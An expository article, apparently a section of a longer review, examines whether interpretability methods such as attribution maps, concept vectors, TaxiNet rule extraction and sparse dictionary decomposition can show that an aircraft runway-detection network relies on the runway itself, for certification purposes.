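A more practical test is whether a map would alert someone who does not already suspect the cue. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examined this by planting artificial cues in sets of images and training models that verifiably relied on them. The explanations tested did poorly at revealing the cue when the user did not already know it, especially if it had no distinct shape, as with a blurred background. Attribution methods also gave false alarms, indicating reliance on a planted cue in models that did not use it.

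Haze and colour grading have no distinct shape either, so there is little reason to expect maps to do better with them. But the side marking that misled TaxiNet was compact and visible, so a map might have drawn a tester's attention to it. The tester could then have covered it, as Chakraborty and Bansal did. Many defenders of heat maps would ask only that a map suggest what to test next.

### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

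Some of the trouble is mathematical. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) consider attribution methods with two properties:

- **Complete:** the scores add up to the difference between the output on the image and the output on the reference, or the average output if there are many references.
- **Linear:** if the output is a sum of terms, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for the separate terms.

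Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, another widely used method. Both methods also give a feature no credit for a term that does not contain it.

The theorem also assumes that the possible models are varied enough to behave one way near the image and another way elsewhere, a condition neural networks easily meet. Suppose someone uses the scores to decide whether a model responds to a feature on inputs near a given image. In the worst case over such models, the rate of correct alarms and the rate of correct all-clears add up to at most 1, which is no better than random guessing.

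A small example shows how this can happen. Let e be the position of a runway edge in pixels and h the amount of haze, from 0 (clear) to 1. Define

D(h) = 10 × ReLU(h) − 20 × ReLU(h − 0.5)

This rises from 0 in clear air to 5 at h = 0.5 and returns to 0 at h = 1. Three example networks predict a corner's horizontal position. The reference image has e = 60 and h = 0, and the image to be explained has e = 100 and h = 1.

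| Network | Score for edge | Score for haze | Corner's shift when h falls from 1 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = e | 40 | 0 | None |
| y = e + D(h) | 40 | 0 | 5 pixels right |
| y = e − D(h) | 40 | 0 | 5 pixels left |

Linearity allows the edge and haze terms to be scored separately, and completeness fixes the haze score at D(1) − D(0) = 0 − 0 = 0. All three networks therefore have the same scores, although one ignores haze and the other two respond to it in opposite directions. A different reference image would not solve the problem, because other functions would cause the same problem for that image.

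Such functions may be a worst case that training rarely produces. If the developers knew that a network's output only rose or only fell as haze increased, a haze score of zero would rule out any response to haze between the reference and the image. But they would need tests or proofs to establish this, and those would already measure the network's reliance on haze directly.

Another reply is to use a method that is not complete, such as the plain gradient. The gradient would distinguish the three networks in the example, whose slopes with respect to haze at h = 1 are 0, −10 and +10. It would fail if D returned to zero at h = 0.9 and stayed there, because the slope at h = 1 would then be zero as well. *Informative Post-hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves a broader negative result that covers gradients, and derives conditions under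 which explanations do become informative, though these are often stronger than one might expect.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on many changed inputs. In the example, eleven runs with haze from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 would reveal the 5-pixel shift.

### Testing for a named concept

A requirement about haze or colour names a property, whereas a map only points to places. Concept methods start from the property. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) introduced concept activation vectors in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. For haze and the runway network, the steps would be:

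1. Collect one group of hazy images and one group of clear images.
2. Run both through the network and record the embeddings at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The direction in which "clear" changes most directly into "hazy" is the concept activation vector, v.
4. Take the embedding z of an approach image, move it slightly along v, and measure how fast the output changes. This sensitivity is S = ∇f(z) · v, where f is the rest of the network.

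Unlike a probe, this method tests whether the rest of the network responds to the concept. In the earlier example, the final stage multiplied edge strength by 1 and haze by 0. For the haze direction, v = (0, 1), the sensitivity is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, which is correct because haze did not affect the output.

The result depends on the example images. If the runways in the hazy images are also farther away and have weaker edges, the classifier might find v = (−0.6, 0.8) instead. The sensitivity would then be −0.6, and the developers would wrongly conclude that the network relies on haze. Rendering each hazy image from the same camera position as a clear one would remove most of this confusion. Kim and colleagues also repeat the procedure with random groups of images to check that a concept's result differs from chance.

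Their summary score, TCAV, is the share of images in a class for which S is positive. It was designed for classifiers and ignores the size of S, so a trivial effect that is always positive scores 100%. For a half-pixel requirement, the developers would need to report the size of the shift.

### Rules extracted from TaxiNet

The main aviation example of testing for named features is *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023), by Gopinath, Lungeanu and colleagues, a team that included Boeing. They extracted readable rules from TaxiNet, the taxiing network. They labelled 450 images by hand, recorded the values of neurons in three late layers, and used half the images to fit a decision tree for each feature. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, here about neuron values. Each path through it gives a rule, such as "if neuron 15 is at most 0.68 and neuron 9 is at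 most 0.34, the feature is present". The team kept only paths that made no mistakes on the images used to build the tree, then checked the rules on the other half.

Precision is the share of images satisfying a rule that really have the feature. Recall is the share of images with the feature that satisfy the rule. Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in a replication study with the same main title, reprint the results:

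| Feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Centre line present | 93.0% | 100.0% |
| Centre line absent | 100.0% | 12.0% |
| Shadow present | 100.0% | 69.2% |
| Shadow absent | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| Dark skid marks | 94.4% | 43.5% |
| Light skid marks | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| No skid marks | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Aircraft right of centre | 92.3% | 95.1% |
| Aircraft left of centre | 100.0% | 75.2% |
| Aircraft on centre | 13.5% | 45.5% |
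| Heading away from centre | 62.2% | 90.6% |
| Heading towards centre | 73.9% | 16.5% |
| **Average** | **76.7%** | **61.9%** |

The rules are short, averaging 3.5 conditions each, and several are accurate, but others are very inaccurate. When the neurons satisfied the rule for "on centre", the aircraft was somewhere else more than 86% of the time. Formica and colleagues attribute the zeros for "no skid marks" to scarce data, as only five training images satisfied that rule.

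High precision and recall need to be compared with a baseline. Among 2,000 test images, 1,822 satisfied the rule for "centre line present". If the rule's reported precision and recall also held for these images, about 85% of them had a centre line. A rule that always answered "present" would then have reached about 85% precision and 100% recall without using any neurons.

Like probes, the rules show what the neurons represent rather than what the output depends on. Gopinath and colleagues also produced heat maps for some of the rules. These highlighted the expected part of the picture, such as the centre line or the shadow of the aircraft's nose, though such maps have the weaknesses already described. They also found that the network was less accurate on images that satisfied the rules for shadows and dark skid marks. Shadows may cause these errors, or they may occur in images that are difficult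 for other reasons. The evening shadow made little difference in the follow-up to Chakraborty and Bansal's study, which used another version of TaxiNet.

Gopinath and colleagues also suggest using the rules in formal proofs. A rule gives a range of neuron values that approximates "centre line present", and a verifier could check the network's output over that whole range. Any errors in the rule would carry over to the proof. The rule for "shadow present" has a recall of 69%, so a proof based on it would leave out 31% of the images that have a shadow.

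Formica and colleagues could not rerun the original experiment because Boeing's TaxiNet is proprietary. They wrote their own version of the method and applied it to handwritten digits and to microscope images of lymphoma. Average precision was above 99% on both, but average recall was 60% for the digits and 46% for the lymphoma images. These tests were easier than TaxiNet in one important way, because the features were the classes that the networks had learned to output, or combinations of them. High precision in detecting the digit 5 is therefore weak evidence that the method would find shadows or haze, which the training labels did not cover.

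Recall also varied between networks, averaging 60%, 76% and 82% on three digit-recognition networks. Retraining one lymphoma network on different portions of the data changed recall by up to 23 percentage points, so developers who retrain a network would have to extract and check the rules again. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026) aims to improve recall with ensembles.

### Cues missing from the list

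Better recall would not help with a feature that nobody named. Gopinath and colleagues chose ten features after several rounds of discussion with experts: centre line, shadow, skid marks, position, heading, time of day, weather, visibility, junctions and objects. Labelling the images also revealed that all of them showed daytime, cloudy weather and high visibility, so the team could not extract rules to distinguish day from night or clear air from haze.

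The list did not include markings at the side of the runway, such as the one that misled Chakraborty and Bansal's version of TaxiNet. Neither accurate rules nor concept activation vectors for all ten features would have revealed reliance on such a marking.

Sharma notes that relevant cues are hard to list in full beforehand because they may be local, mixed together or specific to one dataset. Valentin and colleagues therefore first use an algorithm to find recurring directions in the runway network's embeddings, and then classify those directions.

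## Sparse decomposition of a runway network, step by step

In a trained network, a single number in an embedding rarely stands for a single feature, such as runway edges or haze. A reviewer therefore usually can't tell which features the Stanford network's final stage relies on just by checking which of the 384 numbers in a patch's embedding it uses.

### Why one number rarely has one meaning

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined units in InceptionV1, an older network that classifies photographs. A unit is one of the numbers the network computes at a given layer. One unit detected cars from wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer spread the information about cars over several units that mainly detected dogs. Researchers call a unit with several unrelated meanings polysemantic. Sharing units reduces the number of units needed, and a later layer can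 still distinguish cars from dogs as long as they don't appear together.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that a network that represents more features than it has units must share some units between features. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained very small networks to store five features in two numbers. When the features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important ones, each in its own number. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged like the points of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues call storing more features than there are numbers superposition. It causes interference, which means that the presence of one feature makes others look slightly present too. They say it is very unclear how far their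 results carry over to real networks.

Transformers also do little to make features line up with individual numbers in the embeddings. Elhage and colleagues note that if one rotated all the embeddings and applied the opposite rotation to the weights that read them, every number in the embeddings would change but the network's answers would stay exactly the same.

### What the linear representation hypothesis assumes

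The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent features as directions in the space of embeddings. The more strongly a feature is present, the further the embedding moves in that feature's direction, and the movements for several features add up. Although features combine in this simple way, the calculation that recognises threshold stripes from pixels can be arbitrarily complicated.

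Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week. The weak version is hard to refute because it allows any number of exceptions. Lee and colleagues argue that such a claim is testable only once someone has specified the network, layer, feature and data.

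Whether a probe finds a feature can depend on how the feature is defined. Researchers trained linear probes on a network that had learned the board game Othello. The probes distinguished black discs from white ones with 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. Similarly, a runway network might have no linear direction for "haze" but have one for "contrast lost at the runway".

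Researchers need further assumptions to find directions that nobody has named. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) list three in *Into the Rabbit Hull*: there are many more directions than the embedding has numbers, the directions are nearly at right angles to each other, and each embedding uses only a few of them. They examined DINOv2-B, a larger version of the image network the Stanford model is built on. Using 32,000 directions, with eight per embedding, they reproduced more than 88% of the variation in its embeddings.

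The directions clustered more than the second assumption of the hypothesis allows, and Fel and colleagues suggest that some concepts are better described as regions around typical examples. Some directions that matter for recognising an object are active everywhere in the picture except on the object. If a runway network learned something similar, a direction active on the surrounding grass could still carry information about the runway.

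Even if all three assumptions hold, the directions may not mean anything to a person, as Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They asked a language model to guess what a direction represented from captioned patches of five images, then predict how active the direction would be in the patches of ten other images. The usual technical measures of quality, such as how accurately the directions reproduce the embeddings, did not correlate with success on this test or with one another.

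### A decomposition worked by hand

Under these assumptions, one can write an embedding z as

z ≈ Dx = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃ + …

The directions d₁, d₂ and so on are called atoms, and together they form the dictionary D. Each atom has length 1. The coefficients in x give the amount of each atom. Most coefficients are zero, so the decomposition is called sparse.

Take an imaginary network whose embeddings have only two numbers, with three atoms:

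- d₁ = (1, 0), for a runway edge
- d₂ = (0, 1), for haze
- d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), for threshold stripes

Suppose a patch has the embedding z = (1.8, 2.4). This equals 3d₃, which would mean strong stripes and nothing else. It also equals 1.8d₁ + 2.4d₂, an edge seen through haze, and infinitely many mixtures of all three atoms. The sparsest choice is 3d₃ because it needs only one atom, so x = (0, 0, 3). Reading the two numbers in z separately would not have identified the stripes, because the first is positive for both edges and stripes.

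Checking every combination of atoms takes far too long with a large dictionary. Matching pursuit is a faster, approximate method:

1. Multiply the embedding by each atom, number by number, and add up the products. The total measures how well the atom matches.
2. Pick the atom with the largest total, and use that total as its coefficient.
3. Subtract that amount of the atom from the embedding.
4. Repeat with the remainder until the allowed number of atoms is used up.

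For (1.8, 2.4) the totals are 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The method picks d₃ with a coefficient of 3, and nothing remains.

The method can also pick the wrong atoms. Suppose an edge and haze are present in equal amounts, so that z = d₁ + d₂ = (1, 1). The totals are 1, 1 and 1.4, so the method picks d₃ first. Subtracting 1.4d₃ leaves (0.16, −0.12), and the second pick is d₁ with a coefficient of 0.16. If the limit is two atoms, the result is mostly stripes with a trace of edge and no haze. Yet these two weighted atoms add up to (1, 1.12), and the squared error is only 0.7% of the embedding's squared length.

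The trouble is that d₃ points in nearly the same direction as the other two. The coherence μ of a dictionary is the largest match between any two of its atoms, ignoring sign, and here it is 0.8. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *DB-KSVD*, an earlier paper from the Stanford group, cite a condition under which a close relative of matching pursuit is certain to recover the right k atoms:

k < ½ (1 + 1/μ)

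With μ = 0.8, the right-hand side is 1.125, so recovery is guaranteed only for embeddings made of a single atom. For eight atoms, as in the runway study, μ would have to be below about 0.067. This is possible in principle, since the theoretical minimum for a dictionary of that size is about 0.026. Recovery can also succeed when the condition fails. But in *DB-KSVD*, dictionaries learned from a language model had high coherence, and a noticeable number of their atoms nearly duplicated another. Valentin and colleagues do not report the coherence of the runway dictionary.

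### Two ways to learn the dictionary

In the example the atoms were given. In practice researchers have only the embeddings and must find D and x together.

K-SVD, the method used in the runway study, starts with a rough dictionary and alternates between two steps. In the first, it keeps the dictionary fixed and uses matching pursuit to find a few atoms for each embedding. In the second, it updates the atoms one at a time. It takes the embeddings that use the atom and subtracts what the other atoms contribute. It then replaces the atom with the direction that best fits the leftovers, and adjusts the coefficients to match. For example, if an atom is currently (1, 0) and the leftovers are (2, 0.2) and (3, 0.3), both leftovers lie along (1, 0.1), so the new atom, scaled to length 1, is about (0.995, 0.100). SVD stands for singular value decomposition, which finds the best direction even when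 the leftovers do not lie along a single line.

*DB-KSVD* speeds up the original K-SVD by processing the data in batches and updating many atoms at once. For 2.6 million language-model embeddings and 4,096 atoms, it took about eight minutes, compared with an estimated 30 days or more for the original.

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns the dictionary by gradient descent, the same kind of training that set the runway network's weights. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the basic design. An encoder turns the embedding z into a longer list of coefficients h, and a decoder turns h back into an approximation ẑ:

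h = ReLU(Az + a)

ẑ = Dh + b

Training adjusts A, D, a and b to reduce the loss

L = ‖z − ẑ‖² + α × (sum of the coefficients in h)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises large coefficients, which pushes many of them to zero. Both 3d₃ and 1.8d₁ + 2.4d₂ reconstruct the embedding z = (1.8, 2.4) perfectly, but their coefficients sum to 3 and 4.2. With α = 0.1, the penalties are 0.3 and 0.42, so training favours the single atom d₃. A larger α gives fewer active atoms and a worse reconstruction.

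Researchers developed much of the work on sparse autoencoders on language models, and *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extended it to the patch embeddings of vision transformers. The main practical difference from K-SVD is that a sparse autoencoder computes all the coefficients in one pass, while matching pursuit searches for them one at a time.

*DB-KSVD* compares K-SVD with a sparse autoencoder on DINOv2-B embeddings of whole photographs, with 32 active atoms. K-SVD explained 81.7% of the variation and the autoencoder 79.4%. The autoencoder scored higher, 0.932 against 0.893, on a test of how well single atoms predict known categories. K-SVD's advantage in reconstruction was larger on DINOv2-S, the smaller network used in the runway study, so K-SVD is a reasonable choice for that study.

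### The runway network

Valentin and colleagues took DINOv2-S, a vision transformer that had already learned general visual features from a large collection of unlabelled pictures, and trained it further on runway images. For comparison, they trained the same design from random weights, for twice as many passes through the data.

The network's final stage, or head, locates each corner by a weighted average called soft-argmax. Each corner k has its own list of 384 weights, w_k. To score a patch, the head multiplies each weight by the corresponding number in the patch's embedding and adds up the products. It then converts the scores of all 256 patches into shares that sum to 1, with each share proportional to e raised to the patch's score. The predicted position is the average of the patch centres, weighted by these shares.

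Suppose two neighbouring patches are centred 105 and 119 pixels from the left edge of the image. Their scores for one corner are 2 and 1, and all other patches score too low to matter. The shares are 0.73 and 0.27, so the predicted horizontal position is 0.73 × 105 + 0.27 × 119, or about 109 pixels. This weighted average lets the head place a corner more precisely than the 14-pixel width of a patch.

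The head consists of these four lists, about 1,500 weights in all. Valentin and colleagues kept it this small so that it would depend almost entirely on the embeddings.

About 64% of the training images come from airports with parallel runways, where the network needs the painted colour square to mark the correct runway. The square covers a quarter of the top-left patch. Since the head scores each patch separately, the earlier layers have to pass the square's information to the patches near the correct runway. Valentin and colleagues leave the top-left patch out of the dictionary so that no atom is trained to represent the square.

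The other feature is how they crop the pictures. They assume an earlier system has roughly located the runway, and imitate that system by choosing random windows of 224 by 224 pixels until one contains the whole runway with a margin. If the runway is too big for the window, they shrink the picture first. Random windows keep the runway from always appearing in the middle, which would let the network predict its position without using the picture.

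### From embeddings to 512 atoms

Most patches in a runway image show sky or fields, so a dictionary learned from all of them would mostly describe background. Valentin and colleagues therefore chose five embeddings from each of the 47,472 test images, about 237,000 in total. Four came from the patches the head weighted most, and the fifth was the CLS token, an embedding that DINOv2 produces for the whole image.

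From these, K-SVD learned a dictionary of 512 atoms. The dictionary is small by the standards of this research, with about 1.3 atoms per embedding dimension, compared with about 42 in Fel and colleagues' work. Using at most eight atoms per embedding, it reproduced over 90% of the variation in a held-out batch of the selected embeddings. Valentin and colleagues then used matching pursuit with the same dictionary to decompose the patches of all the test images, about 12 million patches in total.

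### Labelling atoms as content or style

Valentin and colleagues label the atoms by comparing how often each is active in the four visual domains their images come from: X-Plane, Google Earth Studio, ArcGIS and Bing Maps. (LARD 2.0 has a fifth, Microsoft's Flight Simulator, which they did not use.) An atom that is active equally often in all four probably responds to something they share, such as runway geometry, while one that is active mainly in one or two is more likely to respond to the renderer's textures or colours.

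For each atom, the rule calculates the share of patches in each domain on which the atom is active. It then divides the standard deviation of the four shares by their mean to get the coefficient of variation (CV). Finally, it splits the atoms at the median CV, classifying the lower half as content atoms and the upper half as style atoms.

Here are two invented atoms:

| | X-Plane | Google Earth Studio | ArcGIS | Bing Maps | Mean | Standard deviation | CV |
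|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atom A | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.14% | 0.07 |
| Atom B | 6.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.16 |

If the median CV were 0.5, A would be a content atom and B a style atom, although both are active on 2% of patches overall. The rule depends only on how often an atom is active, not how strongly. Because the cutoff is the median, it also classifies half of the atoms as content atoms whatever the network has learned.

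Valentin and colleagues chose the median because it leaves no threshold to tune. They also stress that the rule does not depend on the network's errors. An atom counts as content if it is stable across domains that share the same task, whether or not it helps the network find corners. They can therefore ask separately whether the head uses the content atoms.

### How much the head draws on each atom

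Because each embedding is approximately a sum of atoms, the head's score for a patch is approximately a sum too. Atom j contributes its coefficient x_j multiplied by w_k · d_j, which measures how well the atom lines up with the head's weights for corner k. From this, Valentin and colleagues define a reliance score for each atom:

score_j = ‖W d_j‖ × (average of |x_j| over all patches)

‖W d_j‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared alignments for the four corners. The average includes the patches where the atom is inactive, so an atom scores highly if it is well aligned with the head, often active, and strong when it is active.

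Suppose the alignments of atom A with the four corners are 0.6, 0.5, −0.4 and 0.2. The sum of their squares is 0.81, so the combined alignment is 0.9. If A is active on 2% of patches with an average strength of 5, its average over all patches is 0.1 and its score is 0.09. If B is equally active but has a combined alignment of 0.3, its score is 0.03. In a dictionary of just these two atoms, content would have 0.09/0.12, or 75%, of the total score.

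Fel and colleagues used a similar product of alignment and average activation to find which atoms matter for classifying pictures, outlining objects and estimating depth. They found that the three tasks rely on largely different atoms.

### What the study found

The table gives averages over five training runs with different random seeds. The errors are in pixels.

| | Pretrained | From scratch |
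|---|---|---|
| Mean error on training images | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Mean error on test images | 4.39 | 7.45 |
| Median error on test images | 1.91 | 3.19 |
| Share of reliance score on content atoms | 81.7% (±5.4) | 79.8% (±4.4) |

Both versions fit the training images about equally well, but the pretrained one did much better on the test images. Across those images, its average corner error had a median of 1.91 pixels, which Valentin and colleagues consider typically acceptable for calculating the camera's position. The mean is much higher because in a minority of difficult images, something hides much of the runway or part of it is outside the frame.

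In both versions, about four fifths of the total reliance score falls on content atoms, compared with about half if the score were spread evenly over the dictionary. Valentin and colleagues suggest that this focus on content explains why both versions perform well. They add that it cannot explain why the pretrained version performs better, since the two versions' shares are statistically indistinguishable.

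For four content atoms and four style atoms from the pretrained network, Valentin and colleagues also displayed the four patches on which each atom was most active, with some of the surrounding image. They describe the selection as slightly curated. The content atoms responded to threshold markings, the edges of the tarmac and horizon lines, and the style atoms to rendering artefacts and the textures of the surroundings. They take these patches as support for the labelling rule and as evidence which a certification reviewer could inspect directly.

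The researchers propose that an assurable network must at least separate content from style in its embeddings and rely mostly on content for its output. They conclude that their analysis provides evidence of both, but they do not claim to have explained the whole network, which they consider out of reach for now. On this view, the network's output is trustworthy only when its embeddings contain the content atoms on which it has been shown to rely, and they build a runtime monitor on the same principle. They call the result "the first concrete piece" of the evidence about internal representations that EASA's guidance requires, and leave the ablation of individual atoms to future work.

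## Whether the decomposition proves reliance on the runway

Getting from the sparse decomposition to a claim that an authority could use takes an argument with four premises:

1. The atoms capture the part of the embeddings that the head uses.
2. The content and style labels are right.
3. The output depends mainly on content atoms.
4. The conditions examined represent those in operation.

If all four premises hold, the network relies mainly on the runway and other task-relevant features in service. Valentin and colleagues do not claim to have proved this, and they name several gaps in their evidence. The fourth premise is about the images, not the inside of the network, so even a perfect analysis of the atoms could not establish it.

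### Whether the atoms capture what the head uses

The runway dictionary reproduces over 90% of the variation in a sample of embeddings, but it does not follow that it explains 90% of the output. An embedding z is the sum of its atoms and a remainder r, so the head's score for corner k is

w_k · z = w_k · Dx + w_k · r

The reliance score covers only the first term. Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first has a variance of 9 and no effect on the head's output, while the second has a variance of 1 and fully determines that output. A dictionary with the single atom (1, 0) would explain 90% of the embedding's variance and none of the output.

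The real head has only four weight vectors, so it responds to at most four directions out of 384. If the embeddings varied equally in every direction, those four would contain about 1% of the variation, and a dictionary could miss all of it and still explain more than 90% of the total. This is unlikely, because training probably enlarges the variation that helps to locate corners. But the 90% figure alone does not rule out that the dictionary misses much of what the head uses.

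A fifth of the sampled embeddings are CLS tokens, which the head never uses. The rest come from the four patches per image that the head weights most. Choosing these patches is sensible because they largely determine where the predicted corners fall. However, the reliance score averages over all the patches, and Valentin and colleagues give no reconstruction figure for the other 250 or so in each image.

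Research on language models suggests that the remainder is more than noise. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined what sparse autoencoders leave unexplained in three language models. A linear formula could predict about half of this remainder from the embedding, which suggests that the autoencoders failed to learn whole groups of directions. Larger autoencoders also tended to fail on the same text as smaller ones.

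Engels and colleagues then tested whether the remainder affects the output. They replaced the embeddings with reconstructions of them, which made the model worse at predicting text. They then added back either the linearly predictable part of the remainder or the rest, and performance recovered roughly in proportion to the size of the part restored. Using a method similar to matching pursuit to search harder for the best coefficients reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3–5%.

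If the runway network behaved like a language model, the remainder would matter. A remainder with ten per cent of the variance is about a third of the typical length, since √0.1 ≈ 0.32. The comparison is loose, because a language model has many layers after the point of reconstruction, while the runway network has only its small head.

Because the head is small, the developers could also settle the question easily by replacing every patch's embedding with its reconstruction Dx, running the head and measuring how far the corners move. Shu and colleagues list such comparisons among the standard ways to evaluate sparse autoencoders. If the median error stayed near 1.91 pixels and few corners moved by more than half a pixel, that would show the atoms capture nearly everything the head uses. The developers could also run the head on the remainders alone. If it still found the runway, the dictionary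 would be missing important information. Valentin and colleagues don't report either test.

### Whether another run would find the same atoms

Several different dictionaries can reproduce the same output well. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same language-model embeddings in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They matched the features of the two runs one to one and counted a feature as shared if its counterpart pointed in nearly the same direction. The two runs shared 42% of about 32,000 features on a small model and 30% of 131,000 features on a larger one.

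Many of the unshared features had clear meanings, so a reviewer could not have told by inspection which features were unshared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a sparse autoencoder divides up the embeddings in a useful way but does not list the features the model truly uses.

The runway dictionary has only 512 atoms, and smaller dictionaries overlapped more in those experiments. But the problem also occurs in vision models. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on embeddings from DINOv2, the family of networks on which the Stanford model is built. They measured agreement between two dictionaries as the average match between paired atoms, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. For one common type of autoencoder, two dictionaries that differed only in their training seed scored about 0.5.

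Their remedy is to build every atom as a weighted average of real embeddings, which limits where training can place atoms. When this rule was relaxed slightly, the autoencoders reconstructed embeddings as well as ordinary ones and were about as stable as older dictionary methods. K-SVD is also an older method, which is encouraging for the runway study. But the older methods Fel and colleagues tested include two forms of matrix factorisation with constraints that K-SVD lacks, so the result does not measure the runway dictionary's stability.

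More data helps, but reconstruction is a poor guide to how much is enough. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on smaller samples with one trained on 500 million embeddings. With 5 million embeddings, reconstruction was close to that of the full run, but in one language model only 2% of the features closely matched those of the full run, compared with 29% with 50 million. The paper also proves that runs on larger and larger samples converge on the same features under certain conditions, including that the best solution is unique apart from the order of its features.

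Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report the most reassuring result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on a small language model and estimated that, on average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Removing the features that almost always reappeared damaged both reconstruction and text prediction far more than removing four times as many features that almost never reappeared. The unstable features also occupied much the same region of the embedding space in every run, but each run divided that region differently.

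A certification argument might therefore still hold if it relied on groups of atoms instead of single ones, but only if none of these regions contains both content and style atoms. Suppose an embedding has one direction for runway edges, (1, 0), and one for haze, (0, 1), and the head uses only edges. One run might find those two atoms. Another might find (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), which reproduce every embedding just as well if an embedding may use both. If the labelling rule classes the first atom of each pair as content and the second as style, and all are equally active, then content has 100% of the reliance score in the first run and 0.8/1.4, or 57%, in the second, even though the network is the same.

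In the Stanford study, the content share varied by only about five percentage points over five training runs, so the total may vary less than the individual atoms. Valentin and colleagues list a stability analysis across retraining seeds among the steps still needed. Refitting the dictionary several times on one frozen network would also help separate variation in the dictionary from variation in the network.

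### What random baselines reveal

Stability is not enough either, because a method that always returned the same 512 arbitrary directions would be perfectly stable. One check is to measure how well arbitrary directions perform.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested autoencoders on artificial data. They built embeddings of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some much rarer than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four mostly found the directions that were active most often.

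The runway dictionary may do better than this. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, and Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to its hard limit on how many features can be active in one embedding. K-SVD also has such a limit, which was eight in the runway study. The runway dictionary also has only 1.3 atoms per embedding dimension, compared with 32 in the artificial test. But the bias towards common features is harder to dismiss. Low winter sun might appear in very few images, so an atom for it is among those the method is most likely to miss.

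Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models, with the autoencoders' directions or activation patterns fixed at random values or kept close to random starting values. In one test, a language model described each feature, and the score measured how well the description predicted when the feature was active. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87, and ordinary ones scored 0.90. On a test that edits features to change the model's answers, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and ordinary ones 0.72. A good score on such tests is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

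One can also randomise the network instead of the dictionary. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, fitted autoencoders to language models with random weights. In many settings, reconstruction and interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models. However, *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares how features relate to one another and finds very little similarity between random and trained models. The features from random models also tend to be simple, such as a response to a single word.

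For the runway network, the equivalent control would be an untrained vision transformer of the same design. The Stanford version trained "from scratch" can't be that control, because it started with random weights but was then trained. Runway edges are present in the pixels, and even a network with random weights passes on some of that information. If the untrained network also produced atoms whose strongest patches showed threshold markings and tarmac edges, finding such patches in the trained network would be little evidence of what it learned from training.

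### Whether the labels are right

Under the labelling rule, an atom counts as content if it is active about equally often in all four image sources. An equal rate shows that the atom responds to something the sources share, which may not be the runway. The invented atoms below show how the rule can go wrong, again with a median coefficient of variation of 0.5.

| What the atom responds to | Share of patches in the four sources | Label under the rule | Problem |
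|---|---|---|---|
| Edges of parallel taxiways | 1.5% in each | Content | Moving a taxiway does not move the runway's corners |
| Bottom row of the picture | 6% in each | Content | Position in the frame is not part of the runway |
| Threshold stripes in X-Plane, ploughed fields elsewhere | 1% in each | Content | Two meanings share one label |
| Threshold stripes, sharper in X-Plane | 2% in X-Plane, 0.5% in the others | Style | The stripes are task-relevant |

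Valentin and colleagues recognise that the rule would misclassify an atom that responds to clear skies if all four sources have them. The rule also ignores how strongly an atom activates. An atom active on 2% of patches in every source, but five times as strongly in X-Plane, would count as perfectly steady even though its effect on the head depends heavily on the simulator.

The pictures of individual atoms are meant to check the labels, but they cover few atoms and few patches. Valentin and colleagues show eight of the 512 atoms, from a selection they call slightly curated, with four patches for each. Up to eight atoms are active on each of the 12 million patches, so an average atom could be active on as many as 190,000. An atom's four strongest patches might all show threshold stripes while most of its other patches show something else.

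Sharma looked at more patches per feature and found this kind of mixture. His preprint grew out of a bachelor's project at Jain University in Bangalore. He trained a network to recognise 70 aircraft families in photographs, and it reached 92.2% accuracy. He then fitted a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features to the network's late embeddings, selected eight features that looked meaningful, and examined the 50 patches on which each was most active.

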